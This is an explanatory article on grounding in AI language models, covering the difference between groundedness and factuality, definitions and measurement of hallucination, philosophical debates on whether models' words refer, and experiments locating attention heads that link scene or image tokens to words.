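# Grounding in AI language models and its effect on reliability and factuality

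## What grounding means, and why a grounded answer can still be false

In work on AI language models, grounding means tying what a model writes to something outside its own text, which may be an object in the world, a perception or movement, a concrete case, or a document the model can draw on when it answers. Philosophers use the word when they ask whether a model's words refer to anything, while engineers use it when they ask whether a set of files supports a chatbot's answer. These are separate questions, since a model whose word "Paris" refers to Paris could still get the city's population wrong.

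### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. From the tokens so far, it estimates the probability of every possible next token. Training compares that estimate with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make that token more probable in that context (Coelho Mollo and Millière, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023). This "pre-training" runs for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass a check for correctness.

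A language model's weights come to hold many facts during training. The facts it can recall without looking anything up are its parametric knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured this knowledge by giving models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact and checking whether they could supply it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in the test. Recall was worse under ordinary conditions. For a quarter to a third of the facts, the same models, answering without intermediate reasoning, could not reliably answer questions that varied in wording and direction.

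A model can draw an answer from its weights or from its input. The input contains the user's question and the conversation so far. It may also contain passages that a search program found and added, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An answer that uses no search, documents or tools is called "closed-book".

### Four senses of grounding

Referential grounding connects a representation to its referent, the thing in the world that it stands for. The word "Paris" and a street map of Paris both stand for a city in France. When a machine produces the word, its connection to the city may exist only in the minds of the people who read the output. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Referential grounding in the strict sense is a connection that does not depend on such readers.

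Words can also be tied to perception and action, which is usually called sensorimotor grounding. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses the word "chair" as an example. People know what chairs look like, how to sit down in one, and what a relief it is to sit after standing for a long time. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera would not settle the question of reference, because sensorimotor grounding links one internal representation (the word) to another (the image), and something must still explain why the image is about dogs or chairs.

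Grounding can also mean tying an abstract concept to concrete cases. Someone may recite the definition of "conflict of interest" perfectly and still see nothing wrong when a referee takes charge of her own son's match. The concept is grounded, in this sense, when a person or model can recognise cases of it and tell them from near misses. *Grounding for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a related idea, in which grounding connects abstract knowledge to sensorimotor experience and feeling, including experience that a person has only heard or read about. But recognising the referee's conflict requires sorting experiences correctly as well as having them.

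Finally, evidential grounding means basing an answer on a document, a tool's output or other evidence available at the time. A pharmacist does this by reading the packet before telling a customer the maximum dose. This is what "grounding" usually means in commercial AI. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) calls a response grounded when every claim in it can be traced to a document in a knowledge base chosen by the user, and gives the example of a healthcare company that wants its chatbot to answer only from articles the company considers authoritative.

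Researchers do not clearly separate these senses. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that language technology researchers used the word for any link from text to data or to a non-text medium such as images. Cognitive scientists use it for the way two speakers establish that they have understood each other.

### Groundedness and factuality

A claim is grounded if the evidence it is supposed to rest on supports it, and factual if it is true. A grounded claim can still be false because the evidence may be wrong, and people and models can also make true claims without evidence.

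Suppose a visitor to Sydney gives a model a tourist leaflet and asks when the Harbour Bridge opened. The leaflet gives the year as 1931. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Sydney Harbour Bridge opens*, the bridge opened on 19 March 1932. Workers had completed the deck in June 1931, so the leaflet's mistake is easy to make.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The visitor swaps the leaflet for the museum's page, and the model answers "1932" from it | The model answers "1931" from the leaflet |
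| Ungrounded | The model ignores the leaflet and answers "1932" from memory | The model answers "1930", which is neither in the leaflet nor correct |

A grader who checks answers only against the leaflet will pass "1931" and fail the correct answer, "1932", while a grader who uses an encyclopedia will do the opposite. Neither is making a mistake, and which grader is suitable depends on the task. If the visitor had asked for a summary of the leaflet, "1932" would misreport it. A model can also give an answer that is both grounded and true by attributing the date to its source, as in "the leaflet gives 1931".

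Even when the corrected page gives 1932 and the model answers 1932, the model may not have used the page. Because the page supports the answer, the answer can score well on groundedness even if no evidential grounding took place. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) argues that most tests of geographic knowledge cannot distinguish a model that used the supplied text from one that ignored it and happened to be right.

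*A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) tests grounding with texts written to imply falsehoods, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A model that answers "Rome" took its answer from the text, and one that answers "Paris" did not. The grounded answer in such a test is always false by design, so a high score is not evidence that the model is truthful.

Some fields use a stricter definition of "grounded". *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, counts a response as grounded only if its key claims make valid references to relevant legal documents. If the search component fetches a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model cites it accurately, the study labels the response "misgrounded", although computer scientists would normally call it grounded. The stricter definition suits lawyers, who have to rely on the whole product and gain little from learning which component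 failed.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has separate tests for parametric knowledge, search, grounding and questions about images. Its headline figure is the average of the four scores, so two models with the same average could have quite different weaknesses.

### Fabricated claims and "hallucination"

A fabricated claim is a specific, plausible statement with no support in evidence or knowledge. "1931" is false but not fabricated, because the model read it off the leaflet, whereas "1930" is fabricated if nothing in the leaflet or the model's parametric knowledge supported it. A model can also fabricate claims about a real source. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cited SimpleQA, a real set of factual test questions, and described it as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although its questions were required to have answers that would not change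 over time.

Most papers call a fabricated claim a hallucination. Fan and colleagues define the term similarly, as output that neither the supplied documents nor the model's parametric knowledge supports, and they exclude errors that come from bad retrieval, stale training data or faulty reasoning. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because an outsider can rarely establish what a model's training data supported. To get around this, they made models cite sources for their factual claims and then checked the sources.

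Other papers use "hallucination" more broadly, and in two incompatible ways. The word entered the field through machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. As models began to answer open questions without a document, it came to mean a false statement about the world. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example where the two meanings conflict. A passage gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but is a hallucination with respect to the passage.

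The choice of meaning can greatly change a reported rate. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected answers from three small models to 300 questions with short reference answers, and had a person label all 900 answers for factual errors. They then asked other AI models to grade the same answers under differently worded instructions. In one version, they in effect told the judge model to flag an answer if any claim in it went beyond the reference. In another, they told it to flag only claims that contradicted the reference or were specific and untrue.

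The human annotator found errors in 51% of the 300 answers from the model Mistral-7B. GPT-5.4 flagged about 59% of them under the factual wording and 99% under the reference wording. Under the reference wording, it rejected 144 of the 147 answers that the annotator had accepted. The reference answers are often just a name or a date, so an answer that adds a correct detail fails. In a follow-up check, removing the added details cut the rate of false alarms from 52.9% to 23.2%.

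Not every judge model reacted this way. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged about 54% of the same answers under the reference wording and 52% under the factual one, so it seems to have applied the stricter instruction loosely. A published hallucination rate therefore depends on both the definition and how the judge interprets it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that comparisons across benchmarks are partly comparisons of definitions. If one paper reports 10% and another 30%, the figures alone don't show which model fabricates more.

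### Hallucination against a reference world

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose a way to reconcile the two uses. In their example, a model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation would call this a hallucination, but one who studies open questions would not. Liu and colleagues argue that each researcher assumes a different standard of truth without stating it.

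Their definition requires an evaluator to specify three things. The reference world, W, is whatever determines the truth for the task, such as a document, a database, or the rules and position of a game. The view, V, is the part of that world available to the model. The conflict policy, P, is the rule for which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Together these determine a truth function T(x, c), which assigns "true", "false" or "unknown" to each claim c that the model makes in response to an input x. An output is a hallucination if T(x, c) is "false" for at least one of its claims.

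Applied to the bridge, the scheme condemns "1932" in a summary of the leaflet and "1931" in an answer about the bridge itself:

| Task | Reference world | What the model can see | Conflict policy | Hallucinated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the leaflet | The leaflet | The leaflet | The leaflet is the truth | 1932 |
| Answer closed-book | Historical record | Only the question | The record is the truth | 1931 |
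| Answer with the leaflet to hand | Historical record | The leaflet | The record overrides the leaflet | 1931 |

The last row depends on a policy choice. In Liu and colleagues' own retrieval example, documents override the model's memory, and under that rule "1932" counts as the hallucination again. They accept that such policies can be subjective and ask only that evaluators write them down.

The fit is not as complete as one might expect from a "unified" definition, because a claim can have the value "unknown". In the retrieval example, a model receives a text explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country with no real capital. It answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live in Freedonia. The claim about the capital is "false", but the claim about the population is only "unknown", so it would not count as a hallucination on its own. Yet it is specific, plausible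 and unsupported, just as a fabricated claim is. An evaluator can solve this by treating the document as complete, so that anything it omits counts as false. Liu and colleagues include a similar rule in their summarisation example. For open questions, the same rule would count true additions as errors, which is the problem Valjakka and colleagues measured.

Open questions also have no complete reference world to check answers against. Liu and colleagues suggest using a bounded, dated substitute, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. They acknowledge that an evaluator then measures whether answers are consistent with the snapshot, not whether they are true.

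Artificial settings avoid this difficulty because a program can store every fact about them. *HalluWorld* (2026), by Liu, Gangal and colleagues, uses simple grid-based game worlds, chess positions and recorded sessions on a Linux computer. In the grid and chess tests, it computes the correct answers directly from the state of the game. GPT-5.5, the strongest model overall, gave false answers to 5.0% of the grid questions. Its rate was 0.4% on questions about what was directly visible and 25.3% on questions about cause and effect, such as where a fire would spread. In the Linux sessions, its rate was 5.9% overall and 23.1% on questions designed to test whether it would say that the record was not enough to determine the answer.

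Some of the grid worlds contain a signpost whose text, like the Sydney leaflet, contradicts what the model can observe. The stated policy is to trust observation over the signpost, but even strong models sometimes followed the signpost. Accurate text could also make answers worse. In one level, Claude Opus 4.6 gave false answers 42.0% of the time with a correct notice board present and 28.4% of the time without it.

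## Whether a language model's words refer to anything

### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad explained the symbol grounding problem with a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. A reader who knows no Chinese looks up a word, finds unfamiliar characters, looks those up, and finds more of the same. A patient English speaker might still decipher the dictionary, because she knows what people tend to write about and can guess which patterns match. A reader with no first language has nothing to match the patterns against, and would keep looking up definitions without ever learning what a word means.

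Harnad had in mind the AI of his day, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He asked how the meaning of those symbols could be more than "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

Not every word needs its own link to the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, points out that definitions work well for a reader who already knows enough of the words in them. A reader who knows "horse" and "stripe" can learn "zebra" without seeing one. But she must have learned some words another way, which the paper suggests is almost certainly through the ability to pick out their referents by perception and action.

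Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Their argument depends on two definitions, which Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, sets out. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on paper, pixels or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. The argument then runs as follows:

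1. Meaning relates forms to something outside language.
2. A model that trains only on text receives only forms.
3. Forms alone do not reveal what they relate to.
4. So a model that trains only on text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller supported the third step with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

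The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it turned out. The octopus can send back praise, but it does not know what "rope" and "coconut" stand for and could not follow the instructions. Finally, A writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail here. They also argued that its earlier replies had no meaning of their own, because A had made sense of them herself.

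The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, partly because they have trained on far more text than two islanders' small talk. This counts against the prediction but not against the claim about meaning, since readers could still be supplying the meaning of the advice themselves.

The third step is easier to dispute. People who write about rope have usually handled some, and what they write depends partly on what rope is like. The debate that followed is mainly about whether that dependence is enough for a model's word "rope" to refer to rope.

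### The Vector Grounding Problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it can be enough. They renamed Harnad's problem because language models do not manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Models work on lists of numbers, called vectors, and the question is whether those vectors are about dogs or uranium, or only about patterns in text. They distinguish five notions of grounding:

| Notion | What it connects | Example |
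|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and a perception or movement | "Dog" and an image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog" and "pet" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of an exchange | Two people making sure that they mean the same thing by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | "Dog" and an encyclopedia entry |

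In their view, only referential grounding solves the problem. The other four kinds fall short for the same reason as the camera, because they connect representations only to other representations. They treat logical words such as "and" as a partial exception, because the meaning of such words may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. Evidential grounding is a kind of epistemic grounding, so it does not solve the problem either. Giving a model the museum's page on the Harbour Bridge may correct the date it gives for the bridge, but it leaves open how the words on the page, or in the answer, connect to the bridge.

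Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain meaning through function, to say what referential grounding requires. Their first requirement is a causal-informational relation, in which an internal state of the system carries information about a thing through a chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire. This requirement alone is far too easy to satisfy, since every effect carries information about its causes. It also leaves no room for error, because smoke can't misrepresent fire.

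They therefore add a history of selection, requiring that the system have the state because carrying that information was useful in the past. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, which explains why hearts still exist. Likewise, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When an optical illusion makes these cells respond to an edge that is not there, they fail at their function, which makes the response a misrepresentation.

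Models trained on text have no direct contact with most of what they write about, but human authors do, and their writing carries information about the world into the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with the way people learn. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because others who have encountered it passed on what they knew. In their summary of the argument, written after its publication in February 2026, they concede that a model's complete dependence on information passed on by others makes it substantially different from humans.

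The selection requirement is harder to meet because training directly rewards a model for predicting the next token, which is a fact about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two ways a model could meet it. The more straightforward is through preference fine-tuning, a kind of post-training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and pick the more accurate one. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. If some internal state carries information about uranium and helps the model answer questions about it accurately, training will tend to preserve that state. The state then has a function that depends on uranium as well as on text.

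The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too minor to determine whether a model's words have meaning, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they are not trying to explain why models are impressive. A simple organism can have states that represent something even when a more complicated machine has none. A small amount of training could therefore introduce a standard of accuracy without making the model much more capable.

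A more serious difficulty is that judges can reward accuracy only when they can recognise it. If they cannot check a claim, they may prefer the answer that sounds more accurate, and training will then reward the model for sounding accurate. The argument is therefore strongest in subjects where the judges know the answers or can look them up. It is also strong where a program checks the output, for instance by running code the model has written.

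The other route needs no fine-tuning. A situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer this argument more tentatively and restrict it to limited domains. Their main example is a model trained only on records of the board game Othello, which came to encode the position on the board. Most writing lacks Othello's fixed pieces and exact rules.

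### Why images and bodies do not settle it

If reference depends on the right learning history, a model can refer without a camera or a robot arm, because text can carry the information and training can select for it. Adding a camera or a robot arm is also not enough for reference, as Coelho Mollo and Millière show with two systems. CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, and they see nothing in that training that pushes it to track anything in the world beyond what matching requires. SayCan uses a language model to break an instruction into steps that a robot carries out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so adding the robot gives the model's words no new connection to the world.

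Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion about SayCan follows directly from their theory, but their conclusion about CLIP is less secure. If training a model to predict Othello moves can select for internal states that track the board, training one to match photographs to captions might select for states that track dogs, since the presence of a dog largely explains why a photograph's caption contains "dog". They consider it doubtful, but not impossible, that words in such a system refer to anything.

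They do expect a body to matter when training uses the results of its actions. Their 2026 summary cites Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, models that learn from images, language, and the robot's position and movements. Some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that succeed.

### Meaning from other words, reference from other speakers

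In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the assumption that meaning has to start with reference. They favour a theory in which a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. For example, part of understanding "bachelor" is being able to infer "unmarried". The theory accounts well for words that have no referent. "Unicorn" and "dragon" mean different things although neither animal exists, and a model can learn that difference from text as well as a person can.

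In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) accept that models learn systematic relations between words. But they reply that human concepts have their roles partly because people perceive things and take part in social practices, so a model could reproduce the relations without the meaning. This assumes that perception is part of what makes a role meaningful, which Piantadosi and Hill would dispute. Reference raises a simpler problem. A novelist can give an invented city a river, a mayor and a street plan, until its name has as rich a role as "Paris". The roles alone don't determine that "Paris" refers to a real place and the invented name doesn't. Conceptual roles may therefore explain much of what a model's words mean without explaining what they refer to.

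Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), looked to the community that uses a word to explain what the word refers to. They drew on externalism, a philosophical tradition which holds that a word's reference depends on its history as well as on what a speaker knows. Saul Kripke gave the example of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Many people believe only one thing about Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind discovered them first. When these people say "Peano", they still refer to Peano rather than Dedekind, because they picked up the name from others in a chain that leads back to Peano.

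By this reasoning, the octopus story is incomplete. As Rhee summarises the argument, a model receives strings that people have already used to refer to things, rather than bare strings. If ants happened to trace the letters "Peano" in sand, the marks would not refer to anyone, because the ants have no connection to anyone's use of the name. A language model does have such a connection, since it writes "Peano" because people wrote about Peano.

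Kripke's account of names is hard to apply to a machine because it requires a person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same individual as the speaker she learned it from. A model may have no intentions. An externalist can reply that a photocopy of a biography refers to its subject even though a photocopier has no intentions. But the photocopy refers to that person because the biographer intended to, and a model writes new sentences. So the externalist has to show that a history of use is enough to make the words in those sentences refer, without the speaker's intention that Kripke required.

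Rhee accepts inherited reference but finds the account incomplete. It may explain how "Paris" in a model's answer connects to a city, but not how the model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas or uses the right facts in each context. Rhee instead proposes a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections through which speakers converge on a thing, and thinks models could have a derivative, numerical version of such profiles. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree, since a person who confuses the two cities is still using a name that refers. Rhee is asking how a model uses a reference it has inherited, which the history of the word does little to explain.

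### Norms and borrowed meaning

Gubelmann (2024) argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that the symbol grounding problem does not arise for language models. He traces the problem to the computational theory of mind, which treats thinking as the manipulation of internal symbols, often described as a language of thought. Anyone who believes in such symbols has to explain how they get their meaning. Gubelmann sees no good reason to credit language models with a language of thought, and he holds that the words of ordinary languages raise the problem only if one also adopts a questionable theory of meaning.

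On Wittgenstein's view, words get their meaning from their use. According to Floridi and colleagues, Gubelmann holds that post-training gives models' words this kind of meaning by bringing the models into practices with norms for correct and incorrect use. Floridi and colleagues reply that people use models within such practices but that models do not take part in them. A participant can give reasons, make commitments and answer for what it says. Training adjusts a model's weights after a bad answer, but the model does not accept or reject the criticism as a reason.

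One of their examples of how courts treat responsibility is a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable after the airline's chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist. It is far less clear that reference requires this kind of responsibility. A two-year-old cannot defend a claim about dogs or answer for its consequences, but her word "dog" refers to dogs.

Gubelmann's diagnosis also fits Harnad's original target better than it fits the Vector Grounding Problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not assume a language of thought. They ask only whether some internal states carry information about the world and have the function of doing so. To reject their theory of meaning, Gubelmann would need an argument against teleosemantics itself.

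Floridi and colleagues think that the problem is real and that language models circumvent it instead of solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. For a question in a given situation *h*, P_human(*h*) is the set of claims that a suitably informed person could draw from reliable human writing. P_AI(*h*) is the set that a reader takes from the model's output. The model's answer is sound if everything in it also belongs to the human set:

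P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

Floridi and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks a model for the main inputs of photosynthesis. The human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water. If the model answers "light and carbon dioxide", its answer is incomplete but sound. The answer "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound, and they classify it as a hallucination.

The diagram by Floridi and colleagues includes an arrow for experience that runs from people to the world. The model's route has no such arrow. It runs from a prompt through the trained weights to an output, which a human reader then interprets as a claim. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models exploit the grounding that human authors have already achieved. They regard images, sensor readings and retrieved documents as further representations for the model to process.

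The diagram makes their position precise, but it does not prove that reference requires the missing arrow. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree that a model is connected to the world only through what people have produced. They deny that this matters, because most people's connection to enriched uranium is just as indirect. The dispute is about whether an inherited connection can become the model's own. Floridi and colleagues answer that any internal state that tracks the world does so parasitically, through human grounding. Such states do originate in human grounding, but a person's knowledge of uranium also comes from other people.

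Floridi and colleagues say that a robot only processes representations of sensor data and lacks human experience. But a human brain also works on signals from the eyes and skin, so the difference has to lie in experience itself. They acknowledge that it is still contentious whether a sufficiently rich connection between sensors and actions could ever ground a machine's symbols.

### Selection by the world and selection by raters

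The most direct objection to the Vector Grounding argument is *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023), which appeared in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023. Cojocariu accepts that training is a real form of selection and asks what it selects for. He compares training with the evolution of frogs that catch flies. Frogs whose visual cells responded to shadows went hungry, while frogs whose cells tracked flies survived and reproduced. The selection came from the frogs' environment, and the animal that represented the fly was also the one that needed to eat it.

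Training a language model selects for suitable text, while the standard of accuracy comes from human raters, who have their own contact with the world. A rater compares an answer with what she believes and gives it a score. Cojocariu concludes that the rater's grounding does not pass to the model, which learns only to write what grounded people approve of.

He adds that a history of causes differs from a live connection. A frog's visual cells stop firing when the fly leaves, but a model's states depend on text about flies, whatever flies are doing now. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because outside is now a lethal vacuum. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until new writing from Mars enters its training data.

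Part of this objection would also rule out clear cases of reference. A trainer who teaches a dog to find explosives also decides which responses earn a reward, and the dog has no need of explosives, but its alert is still about explosives. So selection by someone else, for that person's purposes, does not by itself rule out reference. The automated checks now common in post-training further weaken the point about raters, because a program can run a model's code and reject it without relying on anyone's opinion.

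However, the dog can smell the explosives, and a text-trained model has nothing comparable. Cojocariu's point about live connections is therefore the stronger part of his case. Even so, the Mars example may show only that the model is out of date. An astronomer can refer to a star without knowing that it no longer exists. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars. That map is useless for navigating Mars, but it is still a map of Earth. To rule out reference, he must also claim that only an organism's own encounters with things can ground a word. He holds this view, but Coelho Mollo and Millière reject it at the outset.

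### Reference and reliability

A sentence can be true or false only if its words refer to something. "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" is false because "the Eiffel Tower" refers to a tower in Paris and "Berlin" refers to another city. In Kripke's example, speakers who credit Peano with Dedekind's discovery are wrong about Peano because they refer to him. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore allow that a model can refer to things and still fabricate claims about them.

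Floridi and colleagues draw a closer connection, arguing that a model without grounding will inevitably fabricate claims because it cannot distinguish a plausible sentence from a true one. But experience of the world is neither necessary for accuracy nor a guarantee of it. A printed table of capital cities can be correct in every row, and people with a lifetime of experience misremember dates. Floridi and colleagues' own soundness test measures groundedness in human writing, not truth.

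Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a computer filling an untrained model with random weights that happen to match those of a trained model exactly. On their theory, the random model's words refer to nothing because it has no history of selection. Yet both models would give every possible answer with the same probability, so their answers would have the same expected score when checked against an encyclopedia. Settling the debate about reference would therefore not establish how often a model is right.

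## How links between words and things form inside a model

The debate about reference depends partly on what happens inside a model, some of which researchers can study by experiment. They can train a model from scratch and observe when it starts to connect a word with the situation the word describes. They can also search a trained model's internal states for information about the world, then alter those states and see whether the output changes.

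### Two tokens for one word

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on transcripts of adults talking with young children. The transcripts come from the CHILDES research collection and include notes on what was happening, such as a dog barking or a child running to a toy box. Wu and colleagues gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes about the scene and one for speech. At the start of training, the scene token for "book" was therefore no closer to the speech token for "book" than to the speech token for "spoon", and the model had to learn any connection between the two tokens for a word.

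The models started from random weights and learned only to predict the next token. The training did not explicitly reward them for matching scene words to spoken words. Wu and colleagues trained each model five times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of text.

Wu and colleagues then tested the models on 100 common nouns, using ten short contexts for each. In one context, a note records that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured the model's surprisal at "book" as the next spoken word. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to a word, so a lower figure means a better prediction. They then replaced "book" in the note with each of the other 99 nouns, such as "toy", and measured the surprisal of the spoken "book" again. If a model has linked the two tokens, the spoken "book" should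 be less surprising when the note mentions a book.

They call the average difference the grounding information gain. For a word *v*, it is

G(v) = (1/N) Σ_c (1/M) Σ_u [ s(v_speech | c, u_scene) − s(v_speech | c, v_scene) ]

Here *s* is surprisal, *c* is one of the N = 10 contexts, and *u* is one of the M = 99 other nouns. A positive gain means the matching scene word makes the spoken word easier to predict.

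The following invented probabilities show the calculation for one context and two replacements, using natural logarithms:

| Object in the scene | Probability of the spoken "book" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Toy | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Ball | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average surprisal with the wrong object is 3.45, so the gain is 3.45 − 1.61 = 1.84, which means that mentioning the book makes the spoken word about six times as probable. The gain does not measure how good the prediction is, because a model that raised the probability from 0.0001 to 0.0006 would have nearly the same gain.

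Wu and colleagues found a clear gain in Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer design that keeps a running summary of the text. As training went on, surprisal kept falling when the scene matched the spoken word but soon stopped falling when it did not. An older design, the LSTM, showed almost no gain. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how an LSTM compresses earlier text and to its inability to look up a particular earlier word. Compression alone cannot explain the result, since Mamba-2 also compresses text.

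A model might show a gain just because the two tokens for a word often appear close together. To test this, Wu and colleagues counted how many 512-token stretches of the training text contained both tokens. Early in training, words with higher counts tended to have larger gains. Later, the counts explained less and less of the difference in gains between words, even though the average gain kept growing.

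Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned more than co-occurrence. The falling correlation only partly supports this, because it would also fall if the models had already learned the common words and were catching up on the rarer ones. In an LSTM, the correlation kept rising while the gain stayed small, so learning that two words occur together is at least not enough to produce the effect.

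### The attention heads that carry the link

A Transformer processes text in a series of layers, each containing attention heads that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Wu and colleagues estimated how much each of these connections between tokens contributed to the model's predictions. In a 12-layer Transformer, the scene word's contribution to predicting the spoken word was greatest in layers 7 to 9.

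Two kinds of attention head seemed to be involved. "Gather" heads bring information from earlier tokens to the position of the scene word. "Aggregate" heads carry information from the scene word to the position just before the spoken word, where the model predicts that word. To count as either kind, a head had to direct at least 30% of its measured contribution along the relevant route.

Such a pattern could exist without affecting the output, so Wu and colleagues set the output of these heads to zero. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. After 20,000 training steps, the results were:

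| Heads set to zero | Average surprisal of the spoken word |
|---|---|
| None | 4.77 |
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 |
| Random heads, as many as the aggregate heads | 4.76 |
| Gather heads | 4.69 |
| Random heads, as many as the gather heads | 4.79 |

Removing the aggregate heads, about seven on average, cut the typical probability of the correct word by more than half, while removing random heads made almost no difference. The gather heads were unnecessary, perhaps because the test sentences were so simple that the scene word alone contained enough information. After 500 training steps the model had hardly any aggregate heads, but their number and importance grew as training continued.

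This is good evidence that the aggregate heads help cause the effect. But random heads are a fairly weak comparison, since many heads contribute little to any one prediction. A stronger test would compare the aggregate heads with heads that matter as much but carry different information.

The mechanism connects two parts of the model's input. When a note mentions a book, the attention heads use the note to predict the word "book", much as a model might take a bridge's opening date from a leaflet. In this respect, the mechanism is closer to evidential grounding than to parametric knowledge. If the note is wrong, the same heads will presumably lead the model to predict the wrong word.

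It is also unclear what the scene token stands for, because the "environment" in this experiment is itself text written by a transcriber. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can be viewed as a study of symbol binding, in which one symbol becomes connected to another. Harnad's reader with the Chinese dictionary also connected symbols only to other symbols.

### From scene notes to photographs

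Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs and written conversations about them. They converted each photograph into a set of vectors with DINOv2, an image model trained without any text, so the vectors contained no information from captions. To create a mismatch, they used an image generator to repaint the part of the photograph containing the object. The language model had to predict the object's name after a question such as "what is it?"

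The Transformers again predicted the name better when the object was in the picture, although the gain was slightly smaller than with text. Aggregate heads also appeared, carrying information from the part of the image that contained the object. After 300,000 training steps, zeroing these heads raised average surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while zeroing the same number of random heads raised it to 8.11. About a third of the rise may therefore come from damaging the model in general, so this result isolates the effect of the aggregate heads less clearly than the result with text.

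The experiment does show that the mechanism can connect a word to something other than another word. It leaves open the earlier question about reference, which here is whether a link to a photograph is a link to the object itself. Wu and colleagues also found heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-size model that takes images and text, but they did not systematically test whether those heads affect its output. They suggest that activity in such heads could warn of an unreliable answer before a model gives it, but this remains untested.

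### What probes find

Ordinary training text has no separate tokens for scenes. To investigate what a model has learned from it, researchers often use a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from the model's activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. A researcher might record the activations for a thousand city names, train a probe to predict latitude from the activations for 800 of them, and test it on the other 200. If the probe predicts those 200 latitudes well, the activations contain information about latitude.

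A linear probe does little more than take a weighted sum of the model's activations. A more complex probe can find information in less obvious forms, but it may also compute the answer itself from information the model has never organised. Researchers therefore often compare probe results from a trained model with those from an untrained one.

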